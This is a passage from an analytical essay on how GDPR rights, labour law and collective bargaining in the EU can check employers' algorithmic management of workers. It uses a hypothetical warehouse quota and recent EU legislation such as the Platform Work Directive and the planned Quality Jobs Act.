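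The right of access has worked better, because workers can use it without waiting for an authority. The first platform worker to be recognised as an employee by an Italian court, in Palermo in 2020, had obtained evidence through an access request. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let employers charge for a request, or refuse it, if the worker "exploits" the right for purposes other than data protection. An employer could try to use that wording against a worker who requests shift records to prove unpaid hours.

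### Complaints without a worker's mandate

Article 80(1) lets a non-profit organisation complain on a worker's behalf if the worker authorises it. But the people who know most about a monitoring system usually work for the manager who runs it, so they may be reluctant to give that authorisation. Article 80(2) allows states to let organisations complain or go to court without a mandate from any worker. A union could then challenge a scoring system without any employee having to be named in the complaint.

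De Stefano and Wouters reported in 2022 that states had left this provision largely unused, and little has changed. Of the ten countries in Gaudio and Nogarede's study, France has expressly adopted it, the Netherlands relies on its general law on representative actions, and Poland recognised such complaints only after long litigation. The other seven have not expressly adopted it for workers' data.

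It is also unclear whether a union qualifies. The organisation must have public-interest aims and be active in protecting personal data. French law expressly includes workers' representatives and Italian law expressly excludes them, while most of the other countries have vague rules or none. In late 2025, a Dutch case before the Court of Justice, C-523/25, raised the question of how far states may restrict which organisations can bring claims.

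The Court has held that consistent protection does not require states to adopt Article 80(2), because every person has the same rights and remedies. Gaudio and Nogarede disagree, with good reason. The Belgian authority refused to let an organisation combine several individual complaints into one action, so each complaint has to be filed separately. That means more work for everyone, and complaints about the same system can end in different results.

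They recommend making Article 80(2) compulsory and expressly recognising workers' representatives. This would remove an obstacle, but evidence from France suggests that it would not be enough. Unions there already have the power to act under Article 80, yet the study found virtually no use of it in employment disputes anywhere. Many unions lack the technical knowledge or have other priorities. Cooperation may help those that lack the knowledge. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, has worked with the privacy organisation noyb to coordinate access requests by Amazon warehouse workers in several countries.

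### A hearing before the system arrives

Article 35 requires an impact assessment, an analysis of risks, before high-risk processing begins. The employer can still change the system easily at that point, whereas a complaint usually comes after the harm. Suppose a warehouse plans to flag pickers for idle time using software that records minutes without a scan. The pickers know that a jammed conveyor produces the same gap as a long break. If their representatives can point this out in time, the employer can correct the rule before anyone receives a warning.

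Article 35(9) requires a controller carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". The Article 29 Working Party suggested that an employer could do this by putting a question to staff representatives, and expected the employer to record its reasons if it went ahead against their views. De Stefano and Wouters found that employers largely leave unions and representatives out of these assessments.

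The study also points out that employers often lack the expertise to judge the software themselves. A company that buys a recruitment tool remains responsible for the assessment, even if the supplier will not cooperate. The study recommends involving representatives in the assessments because, although they may know no more about the code, they know the work, and taking part would put them in a better position to scrutinise the system later. Managers who believe that their software processes no personal data, as most did in the OECD survey, are unlikely to carry out an assessment.

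Even if employers complied better, representatives would still have little power. The words "where appropriate" leave the employer room to decide that no hearing is needed, and the article does not require the employer to follow the representatives' advice. An employer can listen to the pickers' representatives, record why it disagrees and start using the system immediately.

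## Why does De Stefano want collective bargaining and labour law as well as data rights?

De Stefano argues that limits on employers' power must come partly from labour law and collective bargaining, because the GDPR leaves that power in place. An employer can still hear the pickers' representatives and then reject their advice. The law gives employers authority over the whole workforce, while data rights belong to individual workers who depend on their employer. Knowing about a system doesn't give workers a say over its use, and a system can comply with the GDPR and still make the work unbearable.

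### The employer's authority

An employment contract exchanges work for pay, but De Stefano stresses that it also puts the worker under the employer's authority. The employer's powers to direct, monitor and discipline workers are called managerial prerogatives. Labour law recognises these powers and also limits them to protect workers' dignity, which De Stefano considers one of its vital functions.

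A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would not change this. It could replace much of labour law if that law existed only to protect income, but a picker who received it would still have to follow the scanner's instructions during her shift. She could quit more easily, which is some protection against a bad employer, but workers who stayed would be under the same authority as before.

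De Stefano (2020), in *Algorithmic Bosses and How to Tame Them*, recalls how far employers' authority once reached. In 1884 the Supreme Court of Tennessee did not object to an employer telling employees where to shop, because a father could give his children the same order. Close supervision is also old. Business historians such as David Landes have found that employers gathered workers in factories before they had machines, partly to watch them more closely.

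Software makes supervision continuous and extends it to people's homes. Software from the company Crossover creates a timecard every ten minutes from keyboard activity, screenshots and webcam photos. "Sociometric badges" analyse the pitch of the wearer's voice to detect mood, without recording the words. De Stefano accepts that workers can benefit from some monitoring, such as when a wearable helps prevent an accident or a record proves that they did their job carefully. But a platform that tracks its riders by GPS can also detect whether they are gathering in one place, and act to prevent a protest. The system that workers want to bargain over can therefore make it harder for them to organise.

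### Individual rights against a common rule

An employer introduces a system for all its workers, but each worker has to use her GDPR rights alone. Her dependence on the employer makes her consent doubtful, and it also discourages her from using these rights, because she would have to object to the employer who decides on her promotion. Even if her objection succeeds, it usually exempts only her.

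In a case that De Stefano takes from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a company called Cataphora marketed software in 2008 that searched corporate emails and messages for "idea generators". When the recession came, personnel managers laid off the people with low scores first. If one of them had proved her score wrong, she might have kept her job, but an employer determined to cut fifty posts would have dismissed a colleague instead. She could use data rights to correct her place in the ranking, but those rights would hardly settle whether an employer should choose whom to dismiss by analysing email. Workers' representatives can negotiate over that, and De Stefano considers their involvement crucial when employers plan mass redundancies.

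De Stefano calls collective rights "enabling rights" because workers can use them to obtain and defend other rights. The right of access mainly helps the person who uses it. A union with a right to bargain can win protections that no statute provides, such as a ban on using email scores in redundancies.

However, collective agreements can harm minorities. A workforce might accept output bonuses that suit most people but penalise a colleague with a disability, who then needs rights that her union cannot waive. De Stefano wants to keep such rights. He and Aloisi call the GDPR's safeguards "indispensable", and the Court of Justice has held that an agreement under Article 88 cannot undercut them.

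### A lawful quota that most pickers miss

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that an employer can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure. We can test this with a hypothetical warehouse.

A warehouse has to track its stock, so its scanners record who picked each item and when. The employer has told the pickers that it also uses these records to set targets. It has carried out an impact assessment, deletes the records after three months and collects only the data it needs. Every Monday, the software sets a quota at the hourly rate that only the fastest quarter of pickers reached the week before. A picker who misses the quota three weeks in a row may get a warning, but only after a supervisor has read the file and agreed.

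Suppose the quota is 120 items an hour, or 30 seconds an item, and the employer has defined it so that about three-quarters of the pickers miss it. If everyone then works 10 per cent faster for a week, the next quota is 132 items, or about 27 seconds each, and three-quarters miss it again. If everyone speeds up by another 10 per cent the following week, the quota rises to 145 items, or less than 25 seconds each.

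The GDPR's individual rights hardly help a picker. The records are accurate, so she has nothing to correct, and she has no obvious ground for erasure while the employer still needs them. An access request would confirm the pick rates she already suspects. She could object because of a bad knee and perhaps get a lower quota for herself. Article 22 probably does not cover the warnings, because a supervisor with real authority decides on them.

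The employer is more vulnerable on fairness and the balance of interests. A judge could find that the harm to the pickers outweighs the employer's interest in speed, especially if the judge accepted De Stefano's proposal to read the GDPR's vague terms in light of the Platform Work Directive. Article 12 of that directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. By De Stefano's own reasoning, workers may sometimes be able to use the GDPR to challenge an unreasonable target.

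A weaker form of the argument still holds. The GDPR contains no rule on how fast an employer may make people work, so the pickers would depend on how a judge interpreted its general wording. The employer could also calculate the quota from anonymous totals, which are not personal data, and would need individual records only to enforce it.

Labour law deals with the pace of work more directly. Employers must already assess risks to health and safety, including stress. De Stefano and Wouters mention warnings, however, that employers may underestimate these risks when the new equipment is only software. A court can consider whether it is reasonable to dismiss someone for missing a target that most colleagues also missed. A union could negotiate a quota that is based on the typical picker's rate, stays fixed for six months and excludes minutes lost to jammed conveyors.

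Scheduling software is an even clearer case. De Stefano describes algorithms that match shifts so closely to expected demand that workers' hours and incomes become unstable. He cites a study of retail workers by several universities, which found that such software can produce suboptimal results even for the business because it ignores the hidden costs of unstable schedules. A shop can forecast customer numbers from sales figures alone, so the forecast may contain no personal data about workers, even though the finished rota does.

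Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions, in which algorithmic performance monitoring was associated with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. Monitoring may not be the cause, because employers may monitor most closely where the work is already intense. If it is the cause, ensuring that the records are accurate and lawfully held would do little to relieve the strain.

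Some of the weaknesses of data rights could be fixed without collective bargaining. Gaudio and Nogarede propose that every member state let organisations complain without a worker's mandate, which would make these rights less individual. Workers could also use data disclosed under data protection law to prove, under discrimination law, that a system puts one group at a disadvantage. They might need to because, as De Stefano explains, software trained on past hiring can recognise women by their career breaks, or members of minorities by their postcodes, even if the employer has removed sex and ethnic origin from the data.

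De Stefano and Wouters sympathise with this approach and want a lighter burden of proof for people who claim that an uncertified AI system discriminated against them. But a discrimination claim requires a protected group to be disadvantaged, so it does little to help workers challenge a quota that exhausts everyone equally. Complaints by organisations would be more useful in the warehouse, though they would only enforce the GDPR's existing rules.

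### Consultation and bargaining

EU law already gives workers' representatives a role that does not depend on personal data. Directive 2002/14/EC gives them the right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. De Stefano and Wouters argue that introducing an AI or algorithmic tool can be such a decision. Member states may apply the directive either to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20.

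The employer must consult on these decisions "with a view to reaching an agreement". This is stronger than the duty to seek views in Article 35(9) of the GDPR. But if the two sides fail to agree, the directive does not prevent the employer from going ahead.

Many workers do not get even this much. De Stefano and Wouters found in 2022 that member states often protect consultation rights "somewhat unsatisfactorily". They recommended reviewing national laws and stating more clearly what the rights cover when an employer introduces AI. This sensibly answers the objection that consultation exists mostly on paper, but it relies on the same governments that implemented the directive badly.

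By 2026 Aloisi and De Stefano wanted more than better consultation. They argue that workers who hear about a system only shortly before it is installed have no real influence, and that collective bargaining must cover both its design and its introduction. FinUnions, the Brussels office of Finnish trade unions, also wants workers to have a say before new technology arrives (*Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life*, 2026).

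In collective bargaining, a union can refuse to sign an agreement and, where national law allows, call a strike. "Negotiating the algorithm" would mean bargaining over whether to introduce the software, which data it uses, how it sets targets and what happens to people who miss them. De Stefano also wants unions and employers to bargain over who may overrule the software, since he sees their participation as the way to secure the "human-in-command" approach. De Stefano and Taes argued that collective bargaining is the most suitable instrument for regulating algorithmic management, and that EU proposals gave it too small a role. The parties can also reopen an agreement when the supplier changes the software, which is much quicker than amending a law.

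Many workers have nobody to bargain for them. Even in Germany, fewer than half have a works council. Aloisi and De Stefano's call for a minimum set of statutory rights would partly address this problem, because those rights would also apply where there is no union. A picker in a non-union warehouse could then demand a human review of her warning, but she would still have no one to negotiate the quota.

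The EU also has limited power to fill this gap. Article 153 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike from the EU's social legislation. Every member state must agree to rules on the collective defence of workers' interests. An EU law is therefore more likely to strengthen consultation and encourage bargaining than to make employers bargain over software.

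Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. This supports the claim that employers can involve workers without losing efficiency, but the sample is small, and workers in Germany have stronger participation rights than those in most other countries. The experiment was also about consultation, so it does not show whether bargaining would have achieved more.

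### From platforms to ordinary workplaces

Aloisi and De Stefano want to extend the model of the Platform Work Directive. It gives people who work through platforms the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive also supports informing and consulting their representatives. Aloisi and De Stefano value these safeguards but object that they apply only to platform work.

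The directive also addresses a serious objection to relying on labour law, which is that it often excludes self-employed couriers, whereas the GDPR protects them. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's "rebuttable presumption of employment", under which a platform that denies being an employer must prove that it isn't one. Most of the rules on automated systems also cover genuinely self-employed people, but the ban on undue pressure covers only those in an employment relationship. A self-employed courier facing an impossible delivery target would still have to rely on the GDPR's general wording.

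Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Unions warn that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to EUobserver's own report, Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, so for now many of them depend on the GDPR and existing national law.

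For everyone else, Aloisi and De Stefano look to the Quality Jobs Act, a law the Commission is preparing. They want it to set the same minimum rights across all sectors and technologies. Workers and their representatives would learn which systems the employer uses, what data and criteria shape important decisions, and how the systems affect working conditions. The employer would have to assess risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use. In the invented warehouse, the employer would have to examine the rising quota itself as well as the records behind it.

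They also want the Act to ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, and to give workers an enforceable right to independent human review. Employers would have to suspend harmful systems. Employers would also remain responsible for software they bought from a supplier, so they could no longer answer a complaint about the quota by blaming the company that wrote the formula. The supplier would be accountable for flaws in the software.

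The demand to cover all technologies addresses a gap in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Act classes certain AI systems used in employment as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight, but it does not apply to software outside its definition of AI. The gap may be large. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67 per cent of firms in the United States used software to sanction workers, against 4 per cent in Europe, and notes that most of these tools are not AI. Stan attributes the difference to the law. If that is right, European workers already have considerable protection against automated discipline, though the figures don't show how much of it comes from data protection rather than dismissal law or works councils.

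The Commission's vice-president for social rights, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to adopt the Act in early December 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by 5 December. FinUnions director Susanna Salovaara fears that the political climate will weaken the planned rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

Employers can object that they already have to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act and safety law, and that another law would discourage them from adopting useful technology. De Stefano answered a general version of this objection in 2018, arguing that nobody had proved that existing rules on workplace technology and mass redundancies damaged the economy. He added that a strong role for unions and regulators in redundancies went together with high productivity and innovation. This is a correlation, however, and productive economies may just find such rules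 easier to bear.

De Stefano and Wouters add that advanced AI tools are expensive and often require a company to reorganise its work, so a careful employer will study the case for them anyway and can consult its workers at the same time. Many employers may also have doubts about these tools, since Aloisi and De Stefano report that nearly half of those in the October 2026 Eurobarometer survey distrusted AI for staffing decisions. But a small shop that takes out a cheap subscription to a scheduling app will probably never carry out such a study, so a duty to assess and consult would be a real extra cost for it.
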